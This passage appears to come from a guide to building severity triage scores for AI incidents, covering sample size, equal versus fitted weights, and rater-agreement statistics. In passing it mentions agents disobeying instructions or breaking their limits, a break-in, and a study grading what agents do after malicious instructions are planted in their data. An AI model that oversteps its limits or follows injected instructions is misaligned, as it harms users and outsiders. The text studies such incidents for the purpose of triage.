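For decades, the rule of thumb was to have at least ten events for each variable, so a score with four items would need 40 emergencies. The guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* traces the rule to simulations of how precise the coefficients were, not how well the model predicted. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, tested the rule on more than two million patient records, with attention to items that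 seldom apply. Death is such an item for AI incidents, and 40 emergencies might include only one or two in which someone died.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, proposed a formula based on expected shrinkage instead. The full version has three criteria, which *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (2026) sets out. With the usual targets, the sample must be large enough for

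- a shrinkage factor of at least 0.9
- a drop of no more than 0.05 in the model's apparent explanatory power after correcting for overfitting
- an estimate of the overall share of emergencies to within five percentage points

The designer calculates a sample size for each and uses the largest. For the first criterion, with k coefficients and a target shrinkage of s, the number of incidents is

n = k ÷ [(s − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ s)]

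R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model is likely to explain. If 15% of incidents are emergencies, the maximum R² is 0.57. When no earlier model exists, a common cautious assumption is that R² will be 15% of its maximum, or 0.086. For the example score, that gives 4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.0999), or 401 incidents. The second criterion requires 133 incidents and the third 196, so the example score needs 401, the largest of the three.

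| Items | Share that are emergencies | Incidents needed | Emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 401 | 60 |
| 10 | 15% | 1,001 | 150 |
| 4 | 2% | 1,328 | 27 |

If the model explained twice as much, 196 incidents would be enough for the first row, including about 30 emergencies. But *Separation-like irregularity* warns that the formula can give too small a number for models that separate the two groups very well.

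The item count must include every item the designer tried, not just those kept in the score. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of burst appendixes in children, had 27 events and kept three items. One of the three was the best of four candidates, so the full count was six items, which gives 4.5 events per item rather than nine. If the panel sorted incidents into three bands instead of answering yes or no, the usual model would need two coefficients for each item. Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023) give criteria for such cases in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model using multinomial logistic regression*.

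Medical prediction studies also often use samples that are too small. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias for this reason.

Logistic regression needs the panel's verdict on each incident, and the panel needs a full investigation to reach one. Almost no incident in the AI Incident Database has had such an investigation. The database would otherwise probably be large enough. If between 2% and 15% of its roughly 1,700 incidents were emergencies, it would hold between 34 and 255 emergencies, enough for four items even at the low end.

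METR's inquiry into the break-in took 18 working days. At that rate, one person would need more than 30 years to investigate 401 incidents. Most incidents are far simpler, and at a tenth of the effort one person would need about three years. A large AI company could afford that, and the companies have the logs and tens of thousands of incidents to choose from. But they would have to count related cases, such as the 20 visa applications, as one incident.

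### Copying the experts

If the outcome is a panel's verdict, regression finds the weights that best reproduce the panel's decisions, a method psychologists call policy capturing. Even with 401 investigated incidents, those weights would not show how severe AI incidents really are. If the members find disobedient AI frightening and call nearly every such incident an emergency, item B gets a large coefficient, and more data only makes that coefficient more precise. A panel of consumer lawyers might judge the same incidents differently and produce another set of weights that fits its verdicts equally well.

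The SOFA revision checked its scores against patient deaths. The experts thought that their score for gut dysfunction measured something important, but patients with high scores were no more likely to die. If the experts' opinion is also the outcome, the check can't reveal this kind of mismatch.

A score that copies a panel's verdicts can still be useful, because the members can't read every report and the score can apply their policy to each one on the day it arrives. Members may also learn from the score what their policy is. With the weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the break-in scores one point higher than the broken leg. Members who believe that injuries always come first would have to change either their verdicts or that belief.

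To test the policy, the designer needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the panel, such as whether the incident caused further harm in the next 30 days. Fitting the same four items to that outcome would give a second set of coefficients. If item B's coefficient were 0.8 in the panel's set and close to zero in the other, the panel might be worrying too much about disobedience. But the same gap would appear if people responded to every disobedient system fast enough to prevent the harm, so the comparison would also have to account for response time.

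## Why equal weights often do as well as fitted ones

Fitting weights for the example score would take about 400 fully investigated incidents, and few AI incidents have been investigated that thoroughly. A designer could instead give every item one point, as in the original version of the example score. Psychologists found in the 1970s that equal weights often predict new cases as well as fitted weights do, and sometimes better.

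### Random weights against expert judgement

A model built by policy capturing usually predicts the outcome better than the expert it copies. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1971 that this happens because the model keeps the expert's sound principles and removes the effects of fatigue, headaches and boredom. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he concluded that this explanation was probably wrong. A research assistant had replaced the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each item, so that a high test score always counted in a student's favour. On average, 10,000 random sets of weights did about as well as the weights copied from experts, and equal weights did better than both.

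Dawes and Corrigan published the comparisons in 1974, and Dawes presented them again in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The figures are correlations with the actual outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | People's judgement | Weights copied from people | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
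| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.50 and 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The fitted weights were tested on cases that were not used to fit them, except in the last row, where 0.97 is the best result any weights could achieve. The grades row has two figures for human predictions because two groups of students, at different universities, made them.

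Equal weights beat human judgement in every row. They also beat fitted weights in both sets of students, but did clearly worse than fitted weights among the patients. The patient data had 78 cases for each item, and the grades data had nine. Dawes attributed the fitted weights' poorer results in both sets of students to having too few cases per item. For grades, the best-fitting weights reached 0.69 on the students whose data were used to fit them but only 0.57 on others. Equal weights had no such drop because nobody had used the data to choose them.

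The table is a little unfair to the human judges. Those who predicted grades were students themselves, and the 0.19 for faculty ratings comes from an admissions committee's scores for only 23 students. The committee had admitted all 23, so the weakest applicants are missing.

Dawes describes another study that is closer to severity scoring. Expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated each case's overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. For AI incidents, this suggests that experts should spend most of their effort on choosing and defining the items.

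### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5 are exactly right for the example score. How much accuracy is lost by using equal weights instead depends on how strongly the equal-weight total correlates with the weighted one.

To keep the algebra short, rescale every item so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 (this is called standardising), and assume that every pair of items has the same correlation, r. There are k items, W is the sum of the weights and Q is the sum of their squares. Then

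- the covariance of the two totals is W × (1 + (k − 1)r)
- the variance of the equal-weight total is k × (1 + (k − 1)r)
- the variance of the weighted total is Q + r × (W² − Q)

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Here k is 4, W is 11 and Q is 39. If r is 0.3, the correlation is 20.9 ÷ √(7.6 × 63.6), or 0.95.

| Correlation between items | Correlation between the two totals |
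|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.88 |
| −0.2 | 0.73 |
| −0.3 | 0.46 |

When items are positively correlated, an incident with a yes on the most heavily weighted item tends to have a yes on the others too, so its total is high with either equal or fitted weights. The weights matter more when items are negatively correlated, because a yes on one item usually comes with a no on the others, and the total then depends on how many points that item earns.

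These figures also determine how much less accurately equal weights predict the outcome. If a total with the right weights correlates at 0.50 with the outcome, a total with equal weights correlates at 0.50 × 0.95, or 0.48, when r is 0.3, and at 0.44 when r is 0. Weights estimated from a small sample also give a correlation below 0.50. Equal weights predict better than estimated ones if estimation error lowers the correlation by more than 0.02 when r is 0.3, or by more than 0.06 when r is 0.

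Equal weights do worse when the correct weights are more uneven. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, recounts how in 1975 Einhorn and Hogarth worked out a lower limit for the correlation between the equally weighted total and the correctly weighted one. If no weight is negative, the worst case is when a single item deserves all the points. With four items, the correlation is then √((1 + 3r) ÷ 4), where r is the correlation between any two items. This is 0.69 when r is 0.3 and 0.50 when r is 0.

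In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) made the boldest claim for equal weights, that anyone interested only in prediction will very rarely need unequal ones. Wainer assumed that the items are uncorrelated and that each true weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, then replaced every weight with 0.5 and calculated the expected loss. For k items, it is less than k/96 of the variation in the outcome, or about 4% for four items.

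That figure is half what it should be. The average squared distance from the middle of an interval 0.5 wide is 0.5² ÷ 12, or 1/48, so the loss is k/48, or about 8% for four items. The assumed range is also impossible for four uncorrelated items, because on average they would explain 108% of the variation. Wainer notes that the result holds for any range of the same width, so the weights could lie between 0 and 0.5 instead. The right weights would then explain 33% of the variation on average, and equal weights would lose a quarter of that. This loss isn't negligible, though a designer may well accept it to avoid hundreds of investigations.

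### How many cases fitted weights need

Dawes wrote in 1979 that fitted weights start to outperform equal weights at 15 to 20 cases per item, which is 60 to 80 incidents for the example score. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew samples from large real and synthetic datasets, used each sample to set weights by several methods, and tested the weights on the whole dataset. They advised against regression weights unless there are more than 100 cases per item or the outcome is unusually predictable, according to *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient.

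One hundred cases per item means 400 incidents for the example score, almost the same as the 401 from the sample-size formula. The match is partly luck, because the formula's result depends on a guess about how predictable emergencies are.

The blog Minimally Sufficient explains the result as a trade-off. Equal weights are biased, because they are almost certainly not the true weights, but they don't change from one sample to the next. Fitted weights are right on average but vary a lot when data are scarce. The blog also criticizes equal weights for not depending on the data, which means they can't improve as more cases arrive.

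*Simpler Isn't Better* challenges the threshold of 100. It partly repeated the 2004 simulations under conditions its author considered more realistic for social science, and equal weights performed quite differently. It recommends keeping ordinary regression unless researchers already know a good deal about how the items relate to one another and to the outcome. No single ratio works as a threshold in every case, because the break-even point also depends on how unequal the true weights are.

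Some evidence for simple scores isn't evidence for equal weights. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 criminal cases in which a judge had decided whether to release the defendant without bail. They fitted a regression with two items, age and earlier failures to appear in court, and rounded the results to whole points:

| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
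|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

A 19-year-old who has missed one court date scores 14, and a 40-year-old who has missed two scores 10. With a cut-off of 10.5, the rule would release only the 40-year-old. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 84% of defendants instead of 69%, while the share who missed a court date would rise from 13.3% to 13.6%. Age and missed court dates alone did nearly as well as 64 items in a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees.

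The estimate relies partly on a model, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different decision. More importantly, the points run from 0 to 10, and sampling error hardly affected them because they came from about a third of the 165,000 cases. The study supports using few items and whole numbers, but it doesn't test giving each item one point.

A designer with some data can test equal weights directly. Widaman (2021), in *Interrogating the validity of cumulative indices of environmental and genetic risk*, compares a regression in which every item has its own weight with one in which all items share a single weight. If R₁² and R₂² are the shares of variation that they explain, p is the number of separate weights and N is the number of cases, the test statistic is

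F = [(R₁² − R₂²) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)] ÷ [(1 − R₁²) ÷ (N − p₁)]

Suppose a panel rates the urgency of 100 incidents from 0 to 100, and four separate weights explain 30% of the variation while one shared weight explains 27%. Then F is 1.4, below the usual threshold of 2.7, and the designer can keep equal weights. With 401 incidents and the same percentages, F would be 5.7 and the test would reject them. So a pass with few incidents says little about whether the weights are truly equal. A failure with many says only that they differ, and a designer might still decide that three percentage points aren't worth a more complicated score. (For yes/no verdicts, a likelihood-ratio test does the same job.)

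### Do the premises hold for AI incidents?

The case for equal weights depends on four conditions: a higher score on each item indicates greater severity, the items are positively correlated, the fitted weights have sampling error, and the outcome is noisy. The last two hold more clearly for AI incidents than the first two.

Items C and D surely point the right way, since permanent damage or an injury should never make an incident less urgent. Item B is less certain. A model that follows a criminal's request to help break into a hospital may violate no explicit instruction and so get no point, while an agent that harmlessly saves a file in the wrong folder gets one. In a queue with many reports of criminal misuse, a yes on item B could even make an emergency less likely. The number of days before anyone noticed an incident is also ambiguous. A long delay may mean that harm kept building up,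 but the first visa application went unnoticed for months and did little harm. Wainer advises dropping any item whose direction is unknown.

The least certain assumption is that the items are positively correlated. A and C may be, because information that has spread to several organisations is hard to take back. But B and D may be negatively correlated. An agent that breaks its limits in a software test rarely injures anyone, and many fatal accidents involve a car or medical system that broke no explicit instruction. If B and D are the only correlated pair, at −0.3, the correlation between the two totals falls only from 0.88 to 0.84.

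McClelland's deeper objection is that weights matter only when choosing between options that are each better in some respect, and that the items are negatively correlated among those options. If two items have a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only about 12% of the variation in the correct totals. In that case, it would be better to ignore the item with the lower weight.

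Dawes and McClelland drew opposite lessons from the same example. In the 1970s, Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition that would stop people more effectively, and opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers advising them used equal ones. The city adopted a bullet that stopped people better than the old one and was less likely to injure them. Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights. McClelland points out that stopping power and avoiding injury had a correlation of −0.98, and that weights matter most when criteria conflict this strongly. The new bullet beat the old one on every count, so any positive weights would have ranked it higher. Weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other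 bullet beat outright, and no evidence supported using equal weights for that choice.

Triage differs from choosing a bullet because it has to rank the whole queue, including the many trivial incidents that score low on everything. Equal weights will usually put those near the bottom, but they work less well near a cut-off. Among incidents that score exactly 2, an incident with a yes on one item can have only one other yes, so the items are negatively correlated on average, whatever their relationship in the full queue. The weights therefore matter most for the incidents that a reviewer finds hardest to separate.

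Sampling error is certainly large at present, because any fitted weights would rest on a few dozen emergencies at most.

The outcome is noisy too, because another panel might reach a different verdict on the same file. In the MIT tracker's pilot, agreement between two reviewers on severity was only 0.31. According to Dawes, random error in the outcome shrinks all the weights by the same factor on average, which preserves their proportions but makes them harder to estimate. The added difficulty favors equal weights. A systematic error, such as a panel's exaggerated fear of disobedient AI, would still distort the fitted weights.

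### Equal weights in hospitals

Doctors use several scores that give each item one point. The TIMI score, for patients with certain kinds of unstable heart disease, has seven items, including being 65 or older and having raised blood markers of heart damage. In the study that introduced it in 2000, about 5% of patients with 0 or 1 points died, had a heart attack or needed urgent treatment to restore blood flow within two weeks, compared with about 41% of those with 6 or 7. Its designers had fitted weights first and found them similar, so giving each item one point lost little accuracy.

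CURB-65, for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, a high level of urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older. It needs one blood test and takes a few seconds to add up. The Pneumonia Severity Index has 20 items with very unequal points, such as one for each year of age and 30 for cancer. When Aujesky and colleagues compared them on 3,181 patients in 2005, the c-statistic was 0.76 for CURB-65 and 0.81 for the longer index. The index discriminates better, but it also uses four times as many items, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the weights.

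Equal weights can also match fitted ones because neither predicts much. Holley, Knio and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of functional status on 30-day resource utilization and organ system complications*, used the records of 65,627 patients who had weight-loss surgery. They built one-point-per-item scores for two outcomes and compared them with regression models:

| Outcome within 30 days | Equal weights | Regression |
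|---|---|---|
| Readmission, another operation or a very long stay | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Bleeding, clots or infection | 0.563 | 0.579 |

The figures are c-statistics, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Holley and colleagues chose the simpler scores because they were easier to use and weighted points had done no better. They report no test on separate patients. But with so little of the outcome predictable, almost any sensible weights would have performed nearly as well as the regression.

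The scores still separated groups of patients. Unplanned readmissions, operations and long stays affected 3.5% of patients with no risk factors and 16.0% of those with six or more. But heart failure and high blood pressure each earned one point, even though in the regression heart failure multiplied the odds of these events by 2.42 and high blood pressure by only 1.10, a ninefold difference on the log-odds scale. Weighting them equally hardly affected the c-statistic because only 0.4% of the patients had heart failure.

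A frailty study seems to favour fitted weights. Cracas, Garro and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory and clinical frailty indices identify distinct patterns of vulnerability*, scored 1,160 Italian adults on 23 laboratory measurements and compared the scores with a separate index of illnesses, symptoms and disabilities. The correlation with that index was 0.11 for an equal-weight count of abnormal results and 0.34 for a score with fitted weights.

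The comparison is unfair to equal weights in three ways. Cracas and colleagues fitted the weights to the same index and cohort they used for the comparison, so they treat the result as exploratory. The equal-weight version also counted a result as abnormal whether it was too high or too low, even for measurements where only one direction was associated with frailty, which violates the assumption that every item is scored in the right direction. It also reduced each measurement to normal or abnormal, while the fitted version used exact values. These choices must account for part of the gap between 0.11 and 0.34, and the published figures don't show how much comes from the weights.

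### Rare, decisive answers

A good average can hide a poor result for a small group, as it did for the patients with heart failure. In triage, that group may be the incidents that matter most.

With the fitted weights, an incident with only item D, such as the warehouse worker's broken leg, scores 5 points, and an incident with only items A and B scores 3. Equal weights reverse the order, giving the injury 1 point and the other incident 2.

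Equal weights reverse the fitted order in only four of the 120 pairs of answer sets, although they also tie 27 pairs that the fitted weights separate. But in all four reversals, an incident with a death or serious injury drops below one without either. In one of them, the hospital death falls below the Hugging Face break-in.

A correlation between totals barely registers this kind of mistake. Suppose that item A applies to 30% of incidents, B to 40%, C to 20% and D to 1%, and ignore any correlation between them. Starting from weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5, three changes have these effects:

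| Change | Correlation with the original total |
|---|---|
| Cut item D from 5 points to 1 | 0.97 |
| Remove item D from the score | 0.96 |
| Give all four items 1 point | 0.92 |

A designer could delete the question about deaths and serious injuries, and the new totals would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the old ones. Only the one incident in 100 in which somebody was badly hurt would get a different total.

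The usual practice of giving each item one point also gives rare items much less influence than they have in the theory. Wainer's proof and Dawes's comparisons concern standardised items, which are divided by their standard deviations. For a yes/no item, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of incidents with a yes. This is 0.46 for item A and 0.10 for item D, so equal weights on the standardised items would make a yes on D worth 4.6 times as much as a yes on A, which is close to the fitted ratio of 5 to 1. Standardising isn't a general solution, however, because it would also give extra points to an item that is rare and trivial.

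### When to give every item one point

A gate for item D removes the problem, because the sum is then used only to rank incidents without a death or serious injury. On items A, B and C, equal weights never reverse the order given by weights of 1, 2 and 3. They do create ties, so an incident with only item A ranks the same as one with only item C.

With that gate in place, equal weights are the better default for an organisation that has investigated fewer than a few hundred incidents, if it knows the direction of each item and has no good reason to think one matters far more than the rest. They are a poor choice if a single item should decide the response, if the items mostly trade off against one another, or if the organisation has investigated enough incidents to estimate how much the items differ in importance. If nobody can say whether disobedience makes an emergency more likely in that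 queue, dropping item B would be safer than giving it a point.

Even with equal weights, the designer's choice of items determines how much each aspect of severity counts. Splitting item A into "more than one organisation" and "more than one country" would give a widespread incident two points instead of one. A panel that agrees on equal weights to avoid arguing about what matters most can end up having that argument when it chooses the items.

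Minimally Sufficient recommends that early on, when data are scarce, all of them be used to test a ready-made score rather than to fit a new one. An organisation with 60 investigated incidents could use them all to fit four unreliable weights and have no incidents left to check them with. It would learn more by scoring all 60 with equal weights and looking at which emergencies ranked near the bottom.

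## Whether raters reach the same score

The weights, whether fitted or equal, only multiply the answers that raters give. The Hugging Face break-in can score from 1 to 3 points depending on how a rater interprets two of the four items, and no choice of weights will settle which interpretation is right. An organisation can measure how much raters disagree by having two or more people score the same incidents separately and comparing the results.

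### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of incidents on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who each picked a random tenth of the queue for same-day review would agree on 82% of incidents.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

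Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own share of yes answers but assigned them to incidents at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented queues of 100 incidents, in which two raters decide whether each incident needs a same-day review.

| | Queue with many emergencies | Queue with few |
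|---|---|---|
| Both say same day | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first rater does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 50 | 88 |
| **Observed agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.5% | 87.0% |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.23** |

In the queue with many emergencies, each rater picks 45 of the 100 incidents. By chance, both would pick the same incident 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time and both would pass over it 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time, so they would agree 50.5% of the time. They actually agree on 90% of incidents, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or 0.80. In the other queue, the raters also disagree on ten incidents, but each picks only seven. Chance agreement is therefore higher, at 87%, and kappa is only 0.23.

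Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* warns that it affects every measure built like kappa. For triage, though, the low figure mostly reflects a real problem. The two raters each chose seven incidents for same-day review and agreed on only two, so which incidents got urgent attention would depend largely on who was on duty. The 90% agreement comes almost entirely from the 88 incidents that neither rater thought urgent.

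The same thing happens with real AI incidents. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI failures. They agreed on about 97% of records for each of two labels, "incident investigation" and "conflict of interest protections", but kappa was 0.88 for the first and 0.17 for the second. Both annotators applied "incident investigation" to 46 records, and only one applied it to another ten. One annotator applied "conflict of interest protections" to three records and the other applied it to eight, with one record in common.

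Most AI incidents are minor, so kappa will tend to be lower in a real queue than in a sample that researchers picked for variety. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) conclude in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms. An organisation should publish the four counts used to calculate a kappa along with the kappa itself, because the counts are more informative.

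### Measures for bands, totals and larger groups

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between "routine" and "same day" as no worse than one between "routine" and "within the week". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close. With three bands, linear weights give half credit for ratings one band apart and none for ratings two bands apart. Quadratic weights raise the credit for a one-band gap to 0.75.

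Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with gaps in the data, and with categories, ordered bands or numbers. That makes it the practical choice when different people score different incidents, as on a duty rota. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers rated published evaluations of AI models, and the pair of raters changed from item to item. The two ratings matched exactly on 85% of 390 judgements and were within one point on 96%. Alpha was 0.75 for reports issued when a model was released and 0.83 for later ones.

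Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives a formula whose chance term reduces to 2π(1 − π) for yes/no answers, where π is the average share of yes answers. AC2 adds partial credit for ordered bands. Researchers use these measures when one answer dominates and kappa drops despite high agreement. In the queue with few emergencies, the chance term is only 0.13, and AC1 is 0.89 even though the two raters mostly picked different incidents as emergencies. Neither AC1 nor AC2 is therefore enough on its own to judge a triage score.

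The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical totals. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between incidents, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. It has one version for a single rater and another for the average of several. If r is the single-rater figure, the average of k raters has an ICC of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single-rater ICC of 0.5 becomes 0.75 when the scores of three raters are averaged. An organisation that will have one person score each incident has to report the 0.5. Geijer and colleagues repeat the advice to use at least 30 cases and three raters. They also warn against using an ordinary correlation instead of the ICC, because if one rater always scores a point higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

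### "Substantial" and other labels

Researchers often translate these numbers into words. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, and they didn't take the consequences of a mistake into account when setting them.

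Other conventions use different cutoffs. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on experts who rated the safety of AI replies about mental health, grades the ICC from poor (below 0.40) through fair and good to excellent (0.75 and above). For Krippendorff's alpha, it uses a different rule, that data below 0.67 should not support conclusions. A result of 0.63 could be called "substantial", "good" or too low to use.

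The same ratings can also get different labels depending on the statistic. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1. For triage, a more useful target is the share of incidents one rater sent for same-day review that a second rater would have sent too.

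### The AIVSS agreement study

The best test so far of whether people agree on an AI severity score used AIVSS, the OWASP score for flaws in AI agents. In *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), one rater scored 48 threats to a system that AI agents use to make payments. Eight other people, from universities and industry, then rated 25 of these threats between them. All eight rated the same five threats. The other 20 were split into two batches of ten, each rated by four people, for a total of 120 ratings.

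After two practice cases, the raters answered the 11 CVSS questions and marked the ten features of the agent. Aviv and colleagues computed the severity bands afterwards. The raters never chose a band or worked out a total, so they could not adjust an answer to reach the band they had in mind.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |
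| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |

The bands also matched the original rater's in 111 of the 120 ratings.

AC2 and alpha differ so much because alpha compares the few disagreements with the amount expected by chance, while AC2 first weights each disagreement by its size relative to the whole scale. Suppose a scale has four bands, 74% of ratings are Medium and 26% are High, and 7.7% of pairs disagree, always by one band. If the ratings were paired at random, 38.5% of pairs would disagree, so alpha is 1 − 0.077 ÷ 0.385, or 0.80. With quadratic weights, AC2 counts a gap of one band out of a possible three as only a ninth of a full disagreement. Weighted agreement is then 0.991, chance agreement is 0.371, and AC2 is 0.986. Both results are close to the published ones.

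A high AC2 can mean little. In the same invented case, raters who assigned Medium and High at random in those proportions, without reading the threats, would still get an AC2 of 0.93. Aviv and colleagues had required the lower end of the AC2 interval to reach 0.61, a threshold taken from Landis and Koch. They acknowledge that nobody has validated that threshold for AC2 and that quadratic weights penalize near misses only lightly, and they advise reading the three measures together. Alpha is the most informative of the three here. Its interval is wide because there were only 25 threats, and it runs from a value too low to support conclusions to one that is nearly perfect.

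The agreement figures cover only the severity bands, not the 21 answers behind each one. The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, in which changing one feature by half a mark moves the final score by about 0.24. The Medium band is three points wide, so two raters can differ on several features and still both score a threat as Medium. The results don't carry over to version 0.8 because its formula is new. The raters also scored threats that researchers had already described and tied to a particular system design, whereas the first report of a real incident is rarely that clear.

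### Other ratings of AI harm

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children. They measured agreement between two coders, who worked separately, on a random 150 incidents before the coders discussed any differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the main failure behind it, but both are categories rather than degrees of severity. The nearest thing to a severity rating was a yes/no flag for incidents in which the reports could not confirm that harm had fully occurred but a bad outcome was plausible. Kappa for that flag was only 0.58, which is discouraging because triage requires this kind of judgement on the day a report arrives.

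AI medical scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade errors in such notes as critical, supporting or peripheral. They also had a doctor grade 20 missing facts without seeing the models' grades. Fox and colleagues had removed these facts from test notes for a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The doctor gave the same grade as the models for 14 facts and a grade one step away for the other six. With half credit for the six, agreement is 85% and weighted kappa is 0.63. Because there are so few items, the 95% interval for kappa is wide, from 0.32 to 0.86.

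The doctor co-wrote the paper and wrote the grading rules, so an uninvolved rater might well agree less. In the first check, the doctor lowered four of the models' seven critical grades. Later checks on other errors did not settle whether the models are too harsh. The same doctor matched the existing grade for 16 of 20 errors and graded the other four higher. An independent clinician then matched nine of 12 and graded the other three lower. No grade was more than one step off in any check, but one step changes the response in a triage score with three bands.

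The highest agreement comes from a study in which all the raters were language models. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) introduces a scale from 0 to 6 for rating what an AI agent does after someone plants malicious instructions in its data. Level 0 means no harm, level 3 an irreversible action that affects only the user, level 4 an effect on somebody else, and level 6 a chain of increasingly harmful actions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded 188 logs with an alpha of 0.91. A program that applied the scale's rules mechanically matched the three models' ratings 90%, 86% and 97% of the time.

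But all three models gave a 4 to every log that the program had placed at level 6. There were only three such logs, so this barely affected the statistics. Most of the sample was also easy to tell apart. The program placed 94 logs at level 0 and 79 at level 4, together 92% of the total. The alpha of 0.91 therefore mostly measures whether the models can distinguish a harmless log from one in which the agent reached an outsider. It provides very little evidence about scoring at the top of the scale, where a triage score matters most.

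### Patient harm and software flaws

Hospital staff have been grading harm for much longer, but their agreement is often worse. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Korean nurses applied a standard American harm scale to patient-safety incidents. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for how long the harm would last.

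*The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* shows how kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare. Family doctors who reviewed prisoners' medical records agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was 0.12. When the study team checked 335 cases, it agreed with the doctors on only 69.0%, yet kappa was higher, at 0.37. The doctors often reported harm where the team saw poor care that had hurt nobody. Raters of AI incidents will also have to decide whether harm occurred whenever a system misbehaves without obvious consequences.

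Agreement can be better when trained researchers do the rating. In *Getting the whole story*, two of them graded the harm described in patients' complaints, and their weighted kappa on 101 reports was 0.63. They had left out reports with too little information about harm, which probably raised their agreement.

The AI figures are higher than these, partly because the studies were designed differently. The AIVSS raters had prepared descriptions and a tested set of instructions, and the models that graded agents' actions had complete logs. The prison doctors read ordinary records, which is closer to what someone on an incident desk would do. When the two reviewers in the MIT tracker's pilot rated the severity of AI incidents from press reports, their agreement was only 0.31.

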